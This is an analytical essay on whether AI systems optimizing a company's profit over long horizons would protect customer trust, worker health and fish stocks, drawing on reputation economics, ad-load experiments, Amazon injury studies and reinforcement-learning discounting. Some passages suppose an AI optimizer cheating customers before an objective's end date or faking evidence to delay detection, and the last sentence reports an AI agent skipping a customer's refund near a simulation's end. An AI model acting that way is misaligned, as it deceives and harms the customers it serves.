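Suppose that shoppers need $T$ years to notice. The company then earns $M$ a year for $T$ years and nothing afterwards, which is worth $M\,[1-(1+d)^{-T}]/d$. Honesty is still worth $m/d$, so it pays when

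$$(1+d)^T < \frac{M}{M-m}.$$

In the example, the right side is 2, so the company stays honest if money growing at its discount rate would take more than $T$ years to double. The discount rate must be below about 19 percent for a lag of four years, and below about 7 percent for a lag of ten years.

Taking logarithms turns the condition into $T \ln(1+d) < \ln 2$, where $T$ is the time shoppers take to notice cheating and $d$ is the discount rate. Because the two terms are multiplied, halving the time shoppers take to notice does about as much to keep the company honest as halving the discount rate. A consumer group that tests fish every year could therefore do more than a large cut in the discount rate the company's AI system uses.

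A higher price can make up for slow detection because a seller caught cheating loses a larger margin. The table shows the lowest price at which honesty pays, first at a discount rate of 5 percent and then at an effective rate of 15 percent, which includes the risk of losing the fishing licence.

| Time until shoppers notice | Highest discount rate for honesty at a price of 10 | Lowest honest price at 5% | Lowest honest price at 15% |
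|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 7.15 | 7.45 |
| 4 years | 19% | 7.65 | 9.25 |
| 10 years | 7% | 8.89 | 16.14 |

At 5 percent, shoppers pay a modest premium even for a quality that takes ten years to check. At 15 percent, they would have to pay more than twice what good fish costs for the same quality, and many would presumably buy something else.

Shoppers may also discover cheating at a random time rather than on a fixed date. If they have a chance $q$ of discovering it each year, cheating is worth $M/(d+q)$. In the example, honesty is then more profitable whenever $q$ is greater than $d$. A company with an effective discount rate of 15 percent would cheat if it thought the chance of exposure was 10 percent a year.

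Slow detection does even more harm if the AI system's objective ignores profit after a fixed date. Suppose the objective counts profit for ten years with no discounting, and shoppers need four years to notice cheating. The best plan is then to sell fish honestly for six years and cheat for the last four, because the lost sales would come after the ten years are over. An optimizer may also be able to lengthen the delay, for example by faking the evidence that shoppers rely on.

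Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concluded that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a delay. In one version of the model, sellers choose a quality permanently and buyers come to expect what they get. Sellers then always choose a lower quality than they would if buyers could see it.

### Noisy evidence and reputations that fade

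Sometimes shoppers never get proof, because an honest seller's box can contain a bad fillet and a cheap fish can taste fine. Economists call this imperfect monitoring. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved that under these conditions a seller can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour it would have no reason to choose in a single sale.

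Their leading example, in which one seller meets a new buyer in every period, can be read as a story about quality. When the buyer trusts the seller, the seller earns 2 from supplying good quality and 3 from supplying bad. When the buyer doesn't, the seller earns 0 from good quality and 1 from bad, so bad quality always earns 1 more in the current sale. A trusting buyer gets 3 from good quality and 0 from bad, while a wary buyer gets 2 from good quality and 1 from bad. After each sale everyone sees a signal, which is favourable with probability $p$ if quality was good and with a lower probability $q$ if it was bad.

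Buyers believe the seller may be a "commitment type", which supplies good quality no matter what, or a "normal type", which maximizes its own discounted payoff. If a normal seller always supplied good quality too, buyers would learn nothing about its type from a bad signal and would put it down to luck. The normal seller would then gain by cheating, because bad signals would have no consequences. So it must cheat at least some of the time, its record slowly comes to look different from a committed seller's, and buyers almost surely learn its type in the end.

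This happens at any discount rate. Patience still helps early on. Fudenberg and Levine had shown that a sufficiently patient seller earns, on average from the start, nearly as much as if it could bind itself to good quality. Cripps and colleagues describe that benefit as a short-run effect. Once buyers have almost made up their minds, one more bad signal barely changes their opinion, so the seller loses almost nothing from a single small cheat.

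Trade can continue after a seller loses its reputation, because buyers can still trust the seller more after a good signal than after a bad one. If $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.1, a patient seller can earn up to 1.875 per period in equilibrium, not far below the 2 it would earn if it were always honest and buyers fully trusted it. But in a simple equilibrium that gives this payoff, the seller supplies bad quality half the time, and buyers get 1.5 on average instead of 3.

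Customers who know that a profit-maximizing AI system runs the company would be in this position from the first day, since they would have no reason to think it might be a commitment type. A reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing buyers' uncertainty about the seller. Several economists have modelled this by letting the seller's type change at random.

### Companies that invest and companies that coast

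Quality itself is another source of fresh uncertainty, since it usually depends on past choices as well as this week's. The packing plant needs working freezers and trained staff, and both deteriorate slowly if the company neglects them. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) models quality as a stock of this kind and defines reputation as the market's belief about it.

In the model, quality is either high or low. It stays as it is until a random shock, arriving at rate $\lambda$, makes it obsolete, and afterwards it is high if the firm was investing at the time. Reputation $x$ is the probability that buyers assign to high quality, and the price rises with it. If $V_H(x)$ and $V_L(x)$ are the values of the firm with high and low quality, and $c$ is the running cost of investment, the firm invests when

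$$c < \lambda\,[V_H(x) - V_L(x)].$$

Which firms invest in quality depends on the kind of news that reaches buyers. If buyers learn only from successes, such as a prize that low-quality firms never win, a success lifts a firm's reputation to its maximum. That is worth a lot to an obscure firm and nothing to one already at the top, so firms with poor reputations invest, and firms with excellent ones stop investing until their reputations slip. If buyers learn only from disasters, such as exploding batteries, trusted firms invest in quality to protect their reputations, and distrusted firms stop investing.

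Mislabelling fish would probably end in a scandal when somebody tests a fillet. An AI system might therefore take great care of a label while customers trust it, but neglect it once a scandal had ruined it. A badly depleted fish stock faces a similar danger, even from a patient owner.

Some evidence from eBay fits this pattern. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a 2009 study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, who found that after sellers received negative feedback, they were more likely to receive more of it and to leave the site. These sellers may have given up on quality, but they may also have received bad ratings and quit because their businesses were failing for other reasons.

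When news is noisy and investment is cheap, the model also has an equilibrium in which firms with the best reputations stop investing. *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022) presents a later model in which investment first rises and then falls with the time since a firm's last breakthrough, so even a forward-looking firm takes least care of quality when its reputation is safe or almost beyond repair.

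### Google's long studies of ad blindness

All these models assume that the seller can predict how buyers will react, but a real company has to find out. Internet companies usually test this with an A/B test, which shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results, often after a few days or weeks. If extra ads bring in money immediately but annoy people gradually, a short test will favour the extra ads.

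Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google's search ads team dealt with this problem. They studied "ads blindness", the tendency of users to stop clicking on ads after seeing poor ones, and its opposite, "sightedness". Each ad raises or lowers users' willingness to click, from which Google later earns money. Their work is therefore the most direct test available of what happens when a company measures its objective over a longer period.

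Running an A/B test for longer wasn't enough to measure how ads change users' habits. After three months, the group with more ads differs from the control group both because it sees more ads today and because the earlier ads have changed its habits. The effect of today's ads is much larger and varies with the season and with other changes to the site, so it hides the effect of the changed habits.

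The team's solution was to add a period after the test in which both groups saw exactly the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier. To avoid waiting until the end, the team also ran a second experiment alongside the first. Each day it drew a fresh random set of users from a large pool that normally saw the standard ads, and showed them the new version for that day only. The team then compared them with users who had seen the new version for months. Both groups saw the same ads on the same day, so the gap between them measured learning while it was still happening. (Google identified users by cookies, small files stored in their browsers.)

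Across ten changes to the ad system, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. The path was close to

$$L(t) = L_\infty\,(1 - e^{-\lambda t}),$$

where $L(t)$ is the change after time $t$, $L_\infty$ is the eventual change, and $\lambda$ is a learning rate common to all ten. What mattered most for the eventual change was the quality of the ads people had seen, meaning their relevance and the quality of the pages they led to.

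Because the team could measure ad quality quickly, it could predict long-run clicking without a new three-month study each time. It built these predictions into the objective Google used to judge changes to its ads. Suppose a page shows four ads, each with a 2 percent chance of a click worth $1, for an average of 8 cents per search. Adding a fifth, weaker ad lowers the average chance to 1.8 percent but raises revenue to 9 cents, so the change would pass a short test. If users later become 15 percent less likely to click on any ad, revenue falls to about 7.7 cents, so the change would fail under the long-run objective.

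In 2011 Google changed the auction that ranks its ads to account for the long-term effect of showing each one. The studies also found strong effects on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, suggest that similar attention to user satisfaction could reduce advertising across the internet without hurting business, and might even help it. More recently, researchers at Google and Yale modelled an auction in which click rates depend on the quality of ads in earlier rounds, according to PPC Land's *Google research shows ad auction model shift*.

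The mobile result strongly supports the second premise. Google still wanted revenue, and counting more of its future revenue led it to remove half the ads. But the evidence has some gaps. The gain in long-run revenue was the team's own estimate. The independent writer Gwern points out in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* that the paper doesn't separate greater willingness to click from people searching more or fewer people leaving. The prediction model also rested on few data points, since each one required a long study, and the team found changes to the page layout much harder to predict.

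Google had good reason to care about its future revenue and skilled people to plan for it, yet it later estimated that it had been showing too many mobile ads. It had lacked a way to measure the ads' slow effect. An AI system that optimizes over a long horizon would have the same problem if its data came only from short tests.

### Large ad loads and small losses

Google's users could protect themselves by ignoring the ads, which directly reduced revenue. Internet radio listeners can't skip ads as easily, but they can listen less. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much ads reduce listening among almost 35 million users of Pandora, a music service that is free to people who accept ads.

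From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora assigned listeners at random to nine levels of advertising and kept them there. The service interrupted the music three, four or six times an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two ads each time. Because Pandora couldn't always find an advertiser, the groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour, compared with 3.6 in the control group.

Listeners reacted slowly. In the first month, a 1 percent increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02 percent. The effect took 12 to 15 months to settle and was 0.07 percent by the end, so a one-month test would have missed about two thirds of the final loss. About 40 percent of that loss came from people who had stopped using Pandora altogether. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, which reports a later experiment on more than seven million Pandora users, also found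 that listening took over a year to stabilize.

The long view matters here too, but it doesn't lead to fewer ads. The group with the most ads heard 38 percent more of them per hour than the control group and listened only about 3 percent less, so each person still heard roughly a third more ads in total. Across the nine groups, listening fell along a nearly straight line, by about 2 percent for each extra ad per hour. If that line continued, the total number of ads heard would peak at a load of about 26 an hour, seven times the usual one. That estimate is unreliable because it lies far outside the range Pandora tested, and advertisers would surely pay less for the twentieth ad. But within the tested range, even a perfectly patient owner would gain from more ads if their price held steady.

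Listeners who heard more ads were also more likely to buy Pandora's ad-free subscription at $4.99 a month, so annoying them brought in some revenue. Goli and colleagues had agreed with Pandora's management not to discuss what the company should do in response. They note that researchers used data from the later experiment to design policies that would tailor the number of ads to each listener. Such policies could raise subscription profits without reducing advertising profits, but they might leave listeners worse off.

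Facebook's users seem similarly tolerant of ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 Americans to install a browser extension, which hid 82 percent of the ads for some of them. This increased time on the site by only 6 percent over six weeks, and the effect on a broader index of engagement was about as small after nineteen weeks. A nine-year experiment on Facebook that they cite found that a 1 percent change in ads changed time on the site by about 0.09 percent, close to the final figure for Pandora.

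Both percentages measure time spent on the service, not attention to the ads. If listeners learn to tune out audio ads as searchers learned to ignore text ads, the platform loses more in the long run than the 0.07 and 0.09 figures indicate. Alternatively, ads may not bother people very much. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked users how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks, and hiding the ads made no difference to the answer. They conclude that, with content held constant, advertising is a fairly efficient way to charge for the site and not a sign that it exploits its users.

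Even so, the most profitable policy in their model shows the most ads to the people least likely to leave because of them. Facebook's actual ad loads fit that pattern, at least loosely. About two thirds of the daily variation in ads came from lasting differences between users. A farsighted optimizer protects customers from an annoyance only to the extent that they would react to it, so customers with nowhere else to go get little protection.

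Customers can also react in ways that don't reduce a company's revenue. In an experiment described in the *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025), Google removed European news publishers' content from its services for some users. The number of daily users fell by 0.8 percent, but revenue from search ads didn't change, apparently because people still came to Google for searches with commercial value. Google had an interest in finding a small effect, since European law gives publishers rights over the use of their work. If the results are right, some people used Google less without the news, but an optimizer that counted only search revenue would have had no reason to restore it.

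## Worker health as an asset the employer only partly owns

Long shifts run down a packer's health, much as heavy fishing runs down the stock in the bay. Rest restores some of that health, but it belongs to the packer, not the fishing company. If long shifts ruin it, the company may lose very little, because it can hire someone else.

In the chapter on the working day in *Capital Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx imagined a worker who could last 30 years at a reasonable pace. An employer who used up the same worker in 10 years would get three days' labour for each day's pay. But workers who wear out sooner need replacing sooner, which ought to raise the cost of labour, just as a machine costs more per day if it wears out quickly. The employer's own interest would therefore seem to point "in the direction of a normal working-day".

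English employers mostly didn't act on that interest, though some of them knew what long hours did. Marx quotes a report in which experienced manufacturers acknowledged that overwork exhausted men early. His main explanation in the chapter is that replacements were plentiful. London's bakeries shortened their workers' lives, yet they always had more applicants, many of them from Germany. Some of Marx's supporting figures are loose. To show that potters never became scarce, for example, he compares the number of people in the trade in 1785 with the whole population of the pottery towns in 1861. His reasoning is sounder than his statistics, and some simple arithmetic shows how strong it is.

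### The price of a replacement

Suppose a packer who works at a normal pace lasts 30 years and earns the company a profit of 1 a year. A packer who works at a hard pace earns it 1.2 a year but lasts only 10 years. Each replacement costs $R$. Without discounting, the company's average yearly profit is $1 - R/30$ at the normal pace and $1.2 - R/10$ at the hard pace. The normal pace is more profitable only if $R$ is greater than 3, which is three years of profit from a normal-pace packer, and few packing jobs have replacement costs close to that.

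Patience makes surprisingly little difference to the pace the company chooses. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the company prefers the normal pace only if the replacement cost exceeds 3.1 years' profit, and at 15 percent the threshold rises to 4.3 years' profit. A patient owner of the fish kept a large stock because every fish it caught reduced its own future supply, but even a perfectly patient company chooses the hard pace for its packers if hiring is cheap, because the packer bears the harm of a ruined back.

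Slavery in the Americas is a grim test of whether employers protect workers' health when they own the workers outright. An owner who had paid for a slave lost money if the slave died. Marx quotes the economist John Elliott Cairnes, who thought the potential loss gave slaves some protection, but only where replacements were hard to get. Once owners could buy more people from a slave trader, "the duration of his life becomes a matter of less moment" than how much he produced while it lasted. Cairnes found the worst treatment where profits were highest, as in Cuba, where planters worked part of their labour force to death every year.

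After the Civil War, Southern states leased prisoners, most of them Black, to mines, railroads and plantations. The lessees had paid no purchase price and could get more prisoners from the state. In 1883 a Southern employer said that owners had had a reason to look after slaves, but lessees had none to look after convicts. Matthew Mancini took the title of his history of convict leasing, *One Dies, Get Another* (1996), from that remark. According to David Oshinsky's *Worse Than Slavery* (1996), 126 of Mississippi's 735 Black state convicts died in 1882, about one in six, compared with 2 of 83 white convicts. The gap between the two groups means the lease terms can't be the whole explanation, since race also affected how the state and the lessees treated prisoners. Still, the lessees' incentives were close to those in the example when $R$ is near zero.

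Marx also blamed competition. In 1863, 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked for a law to limit children's working hours because they couldn't get all manufacturers to keep to a voluntary agreement.

### Job turnover and spending on health

Many employers want to keep their workers, but some workers leave, and the employer then stops benefiting from what it spent on their health. In *Dynamic Inefficiencies in an Employment-Based Health Insurance System*, Fang and Gavazza (2011) studied this effect in the United States, where most working-age people get health insurance through an employer.

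Their model has two periods and no discounting. In the first period, the employer and the worker together choose how much medical care $m$ to buy, at a price of $p$ per unit. More care leads to better health $h$ in the second period, and a worker with health $h$ produces $f(h)$ at any firm. With probability $q$ the worker leaves and earns a wage of $v(h)$ elsewhere. The crucial assumption is that $v'(h) < f'(h)$, so better health raises output by more than it raises the wage another firm would pay, and the new employer keeps the difference. The employer and worker buy care until

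$$\bigl[\,q\,v'(h) + (1-q)\,f'(h)\,\bigr]\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial m} = p.$$

The amount of care that is best for society would satisfy $f'(h)\,\partial h/\partial m = p$, which leaves out the smaller term $v'(h)$. Suppose one more dollar of care would raise the worker's later output by $1.20 but the outside wage by only $0.60. If the worker has a 20 percent chance of leaving, the pair expects a return of $1.08 and buys the care. If the chance is 50 percent, the pair expects $0.90 and doesn't buy it, although the care is still worth $1.20 to society.

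The model has no discounting, so impatience doesn't cause this loss. The third premise of the argument fails because someone else collects part of the return. But turnover alone wouldn't cause the problem. If outside wages rose as fast as output, workers who moved would keep the whole benefit of their health, and they could pay for the care themselves by accepting lower wages at first.

Fang and Gavazza tested the model on surveys of American workers from 1996 to 2006. People in poor health may change jobs more or less often than others, which would distort a simple comparison, so they used plant closures in each worker's industry and region, which end jobs for reasons unrelated to any one worker's health. They estimated that workers whose job tenure was 10 percent longer spent 5 to 8 percent more a year on medical care and were more likely to see a doctor at least once a year. Without the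 adjustment for plant closures, the difference in spending is only about 0.3 percent, so the size of the result depends heavily on the method.

British data support the explanation. Britain's national health system pays for care regardless of employer, and British workers with longer tenure were no more likely to see a doctor. If the American pattern had arisen only because steady jobs attract people who look after themselves, it should have appeared in Britain too.

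Among American retirees, those who had stayed longer in their main job spent less on medical care and reported better health. Fang and Gavazza combined the two results in a rough calculation. It compares two people who work for 45 years and are retired for 15. The one with the more stable job spends about $500 a year more on care while working and $4,160 a year less in retirement, so each extra dollar saves about $2.80 later. (A different measure of how much tenure varies between people lowers this to $1.70.)

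The $2.80 figure leaves out discounting, as Fang and Gavazza say, which matters a great deal over 60 years. At a discount rate of about 3 percent, the savings only just cover the cost, and at 5 percent they cover little more than half of it. Medical prices had been rising faster than the interest rate, which makes the future savings worth more, and the calculation puts no value on a longer or healthier life. But even if an employer could collect the savings, it would need to be very patient to find the investment attractive on financial grounds alone. Employers can't collect them, because the savings arrive after the worker has retired, when public insurance covers almost everyone.

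### Harm that appears decades later

Some work causes harm that barely shows while the worker is still employed. Asbestos, a mineral fibre used for insulation, often takes 30 years or more to cause cancer. During those years the worker works as well as anyone else, so the harm does not appear in the employer's output figures.

The employer's main financial reason to prevent such a harm is that it may have to pay compensation. A payment of $1,000,000 due in 30 years has a present value of about $57,000 at a discount rate of 10 percent. If the firm also has a 5 percent chance each year of closing, its effective discount rate is 15 percent and the present value falls to about $15,000. A ventilation system that cost $20,000 and prevented the harm would then lose the firm money.

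A more patient firm would give the same payment much more weight. At a discount rate of 2 percent and with no risk of closing, the payment's present value is about $552,000. But patience matters only if the law will make the firm pay. Large numbers of American asbestos victims began to sue only in the 1970s, decades after doctors had linked the dust to lung disease. A farsighted company in 1940 would have had to foresee both the cancers and the change in the courts.

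Bankruptcy also limits what a company can lose, so a company that already expects enough claims to bankrupt it has no financial reason to prevent more. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims it expected. The trust that took over those claims has paid most victims a small fraction of what their claims were worth.

### Whether healthier workers bring in more money

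Employers find the return on worker health hard to measure as well as hard to collect. Many American companies run wellness programmes that offer health screening, exercise classes and advice, and early studies often found that these programmes paid for themselves. Those studies mostly compared employees who joined with employees who didn't.

Two randomized trials found very little effect. *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (Zirui Song and Katherine Baicker, 2019) followed about 33,000 employees of an American warehouse retailer, which introduced a wellness programme at 20 randomly chosen sites out of 160. After 18 months, employees at those sites were more likely to report exercising regularly and managing their weight, but their clinical measurements, medical spending, absences and job performance did not differ significantly from those at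 the other sites.

Damon Jones, David Molitor and Julian Reif (2019), in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, randomly offered a wellness programme to some of nearly 5,000 employees at the University of Illinois. After more than two years they found no significant effect on medical spending, productivity or how healthy people said they were. Employees who chose to join already had lower medical spending in the year before the programme began, which is why earlier studies had made such programmes look effective.

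Since neither programme clearly improved anyone's health, an employer can't use the trials to estimate what better health would be worth. The trials are stronger evidence of how easily an employer can misjudge the return on such programmes. An AI system that learned only from the company's past records would find that members of the programme cost less, and might spend heavily on it even if it had no effect.

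There is better evidence that workers' mood brings an immediate return. Clément Bellet, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and George Ward (2024), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, surveyed sales staff at 11 British Telecom call centres every week for six months. They used changes in the local weather to separate the effect of mood on sales from the effect of sales on mood. In happier weeks, staff made more calls an hour and turned more of them into sales. A week of good mood is not the same as health, but the employer gets this return within days, so it has a reason to care about mood even if its objective covers only the current quarter and half of the staff will leave within months.

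### Amazon's studies of pace and injury

Amazon has unusually good data on its workers' pace and injuries. In December 2024, staff of Senator Bernie Sanders, a prominent critic of the company, published the Senate HELP Committee report *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*. The report draws on interviews with 135 people and on some of Amazon's internal documents.

In 2020, Amazon began a study called Project Soteria to find out why its warehouse injuries had fallen by 40 percent early in the pandemic. During those months it had stopped automatically disciplining the slowest workers and had allowed unlimited unpaid time off. The project's analysts examined 42 possible factors in data on about 423,000 employees and concluded that both changes had helped. For an average full-time worker, 15 more hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 percent.

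The analysts recommended keeping the pause in discipline and giving workers more time off. According to the Senate HELP Committee, senior leaders rejected both ideas and asked for ways to reduce injuries without slowing the work. By August 2020 the project team was looking for policies that would "maximize rates/productivity" while keeping the likelihood of injury below a threshold. An optimizer with that goal would have no reason to reduce injuries once they were under the threshold, and would have a reason to let them rise if they were well below it.

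The most direct evidence on the long-run argument comes from a 2021 trial at an Amazon warehouse in Washington state. Pickers, who take items from the shelves, spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job. Injuries to muscles and joints fell by half. The pickers' average speed first dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the three-month trial it was above its starting level. The evidence is thin because the trial covered only one warehouse for three months. If the result is right, though, protecting the pickers lowered output for a few weeks and then raised it, so a manager would have needed only a little patience to see the benefit. The committee found no evidence that Amazon made the scheme permanent, although the company has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation.

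Another internal study, Project Elderwand, recommended a limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift to protect workers' backs, down from an average of 2,398. The project estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1 percent. Picks would fall by the same percentage, so the estimate appears to assume that risk is proportional to the number of picks. According to the same document, injury risk rises by 0.7 to 0.9 percent for every 100 additional items. If that is a relative increase, the limit would reduce risk by only 3 or 4 percent. Amazon tested software meant to enforce the limit with breaks, decided that the software didn't work, and never adopted the limit.

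In its reply, Amazon called Project Soteria analytically unsound and said it had never used the project's work. In 2022 a second internal team of economists, engineers and scientists had reviewed the data and found that faster workers had fewer injuries. The team suggested that slower workers were more prone to injury in the first place. But its data didn't follow individual workers over time, and the team acknowledged in its report that some people may have been slow because they were already hurt. The review also came two years after leaders had turned down the first proposals. The reason recorded in the documents from 2020 was productivity, with no mention of faulty statistics.

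A court case gives Amazon a stronger argument. After six weeks of testimony, a judge in Washington state ruled that the state's safety regulator had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous, and the ruling survived an appeal. Amazon also reports that its US recordable injury rate fell by 28 percent between 2019 and 2023 while its deliveries became faster. That trend is good for workers, but it is little evidence about the effects of pace, because Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers, not to pushing people harder.

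The internal studies therefore leave it uncertain how much pace affects injuries. We can learn more from them about how the company made decisions. It had the data and analysts to look for a long-run return on its workers' health, and when a proposal threatened to slow the work, its leaders asked for a different one.

### When replacements become scarce

Amazon's turnover helps to explain why that return may have looked small. Del Rey, in *Leaked Amazon memo warns the company is running out of people*, reported in 2022 on internal research from the previous year. Attrition at Amazon was 123 percent in 2019 and 159 percent in 2020, compared with 59 percent in 2020 for American transport and warehousing as a whole. If every worker were equally likely to leave at any time, a rate of 159 percent would mean that only about one in five was still there a year later. At the rate for the whole sector,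 more than half would be. Even with no discounting, then, a health benefit that took a year to arrive would be worth about a fifth as much to Amazon as one that arrived today. (In practice many people leave within weeks and others stay for years, so the return on the long-serving workers is higher.)

According to the research, if nothing changed, Amazon would "deplete the available labor supply in the US network by 2024" and would run out of workers around Phoenix, Arizona, by the end of 2021. Unlike the bakeries in Marx's chapter, a company this large can use up the local supply of workers by itself. It therefore has a reason to conserve that supply, much as the sole owner of a bay has a reason to conserve its fish.

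Amazon's managers seem to have responded in this way. A former manager in Phoenix told Del Rey that the company had stopped enforcing many of its rules and that getting fired had become almost impossible. The researchers estimated that raising the minimum wage by $1.50 an hour would give Amazon three more years of hiring, as would cutting attrition back to its 2019 level. They also considered more automation, longer weekly hours for existing staff and better warehouse locations.

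Safer work could help Amazon keep workers, but most of these measures would ease the shortage without making anyone healthier. Amazon was short of people willing to take the job, and a company can find more of them by paying more or recruiting from further away. According to Marx, Lancashire's cotton manufacturers sent agents across the rural south of England in 1860 to find workers, and when the agents found too few, the manufacturers asked the government for poor children from the workhouses.

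The forecast was never properly tested, because Amazon raised its average starting pay to more than $18 an hour in late 2021. By the following spring, it had too many workers in some areas. When it replied to the Senate report, it had more than 800,000 frontline workers in the United States.

Governments can make injuries more expensive for employers even where replacing workers is cheap, but so far the fines have been small. The Senate HELP Committee found that federal regulators had proposed less than $300,000 in penalties for more than 50 violations at Amazon over two years, while the company's profit in 2023 alone was $36.9 billion. In August 2026 the federal safety agency extended its warehouse inspection programme for another five years, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance* (2026). Union members at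 an Amazon warehouse in New York also won a state investigation after injuries there, as Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* describes.

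## What makes an AI system farsighted

In the earlier examples, the fishing company's AI system had an assumed discount rate of 5 or 15 percent. The weight a real AI system gives to future outcomes, if any, comes from the objective its developers write, the training that turns this objective into behaviour, and sometimes how long the company expects to keep using the system, rather than from better planning.

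An AI system can foresee the collapse of the bay and still cause it if its objective horizon is short, meaning that its objective counts only near-term outcomes. The argument that farsighted optimizers would preserve worker health, customer trust and natural resources requires a system that can plan far ahead and also has a long objective horizon. Growing capability extends how far ahead a system can plan, but it doesn't lengthen the objective horizon.

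### Longer tasks

The best-known measure of planning ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task, fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the human time rises, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

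In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (March 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included a suite with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. If that rate continued, within about twenty months AI agents would be able to finish tasks that take a person a full year.

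The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of human time also aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

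METR's "time horizon" measures the length of tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they take people. It doesn't measure how long the agent can work alone, and METR notes that agents usually finish their successful tasks several times faster than people do. It also doesn't measure an objective horizon, because each task comes with a test of success, and an agent gets the same score whether or not it would give up a dollar this year for two dollars next year. An agent that could do a year of human work might still use that ability to plan how to empty the bay by December.

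The November results also suggest that planning ability may grow more slowly where it matters most to the argument. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. According to the article, training by trial and error works well for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and less well where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. It takes a long time to confirm whether a rest day prevented a back injury or a better label won a customer for life.

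### Discount factors and the length of a step

Reinforcement learning is the usual form of training by trial and error. The system takes a series of steps, receives a numerical reward after each, and learns to choose actions that lead to more reward in total. Developers set its patience with a discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1. The system maximizes the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots,$$

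where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this myopic optimization.

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the weights on all present and future rewards add up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so engineers say the effective horizon is about 100 steps. A reward 100 steps away counts 37 percent as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away counts less than 1 percent as much.

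How patient a discount factor of 0.99 per step makes a system depends on the length of the step. The table converts this factor into a yearly rate, compounded continuously as in the harvesting rule, and gives the fish stock the company would keep in the version of the harvesting example without fishing costs.

| Length of a step | Weight on a reward one year away | Yearly discount rate | Fish kept, out of 100 |
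|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3% | 367% | 0 |
| Week | 59% | 52% | 0 |
| Month | 89% | 12% | 38 |
| Quarter | 96% | 4% | 46 |

An AI system that revises its fishing plan every quarter would preserve the bay's fish, while one with the same discount factor that sends out boats every morning would deplete them, because the discount applies at each decision. To match a yearly discount rate of 5 percent with daily decisions, developers would need a discount factor of about 0.99986.

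Developers may also choose a shorter horizon because it can make learning more reliable. Farquhar and colleagues mention earlier work that used one to prevent overfitting, which is the tendency to learn accidents of the training data. An engineering decision unrelated to fishing would then determine how much weight the system gives to next year's fish.

### End dates

Developers usually train such systems in episodes, which are runs of limited length after which everything resets. The system gets no reward after an episode ends, so even with $\gamma = 1$, meaning it doesn't discount future rewards at all, it has no reason to leave anything of value behind.

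Suppose the company starts with 50 units of fish, doesn't discount, and counts its catch for ten years only. Its boats can catch at most 25 units a year, twice the maximum sustainable yield. Without an end date it would hold the stock at 50 forever and catch 12.5 units a year. With the end date, the best plan is to do that for almost seven years and then send out every boat. Because the remaining fish go on breeding, the time needed to clear the bay is

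$$\int_0^{50} \frac{\mathrm{d}k}{25 - 0.5k(1 - k/100)} = \pi \approx 3.1 \text{ years},$$

so the company starts 3.1 years before the end and catches the last fish on the last day. It lands about 164 units over the decade, compared with 125 if it had fished sustainably throughout. A hundred-year objective would protect the bay for longer, but the final 3.1 years would be the same. There are signs of this in practice: one AI agent running a simulated business skipped a customer's refund as the simulation neared its end.

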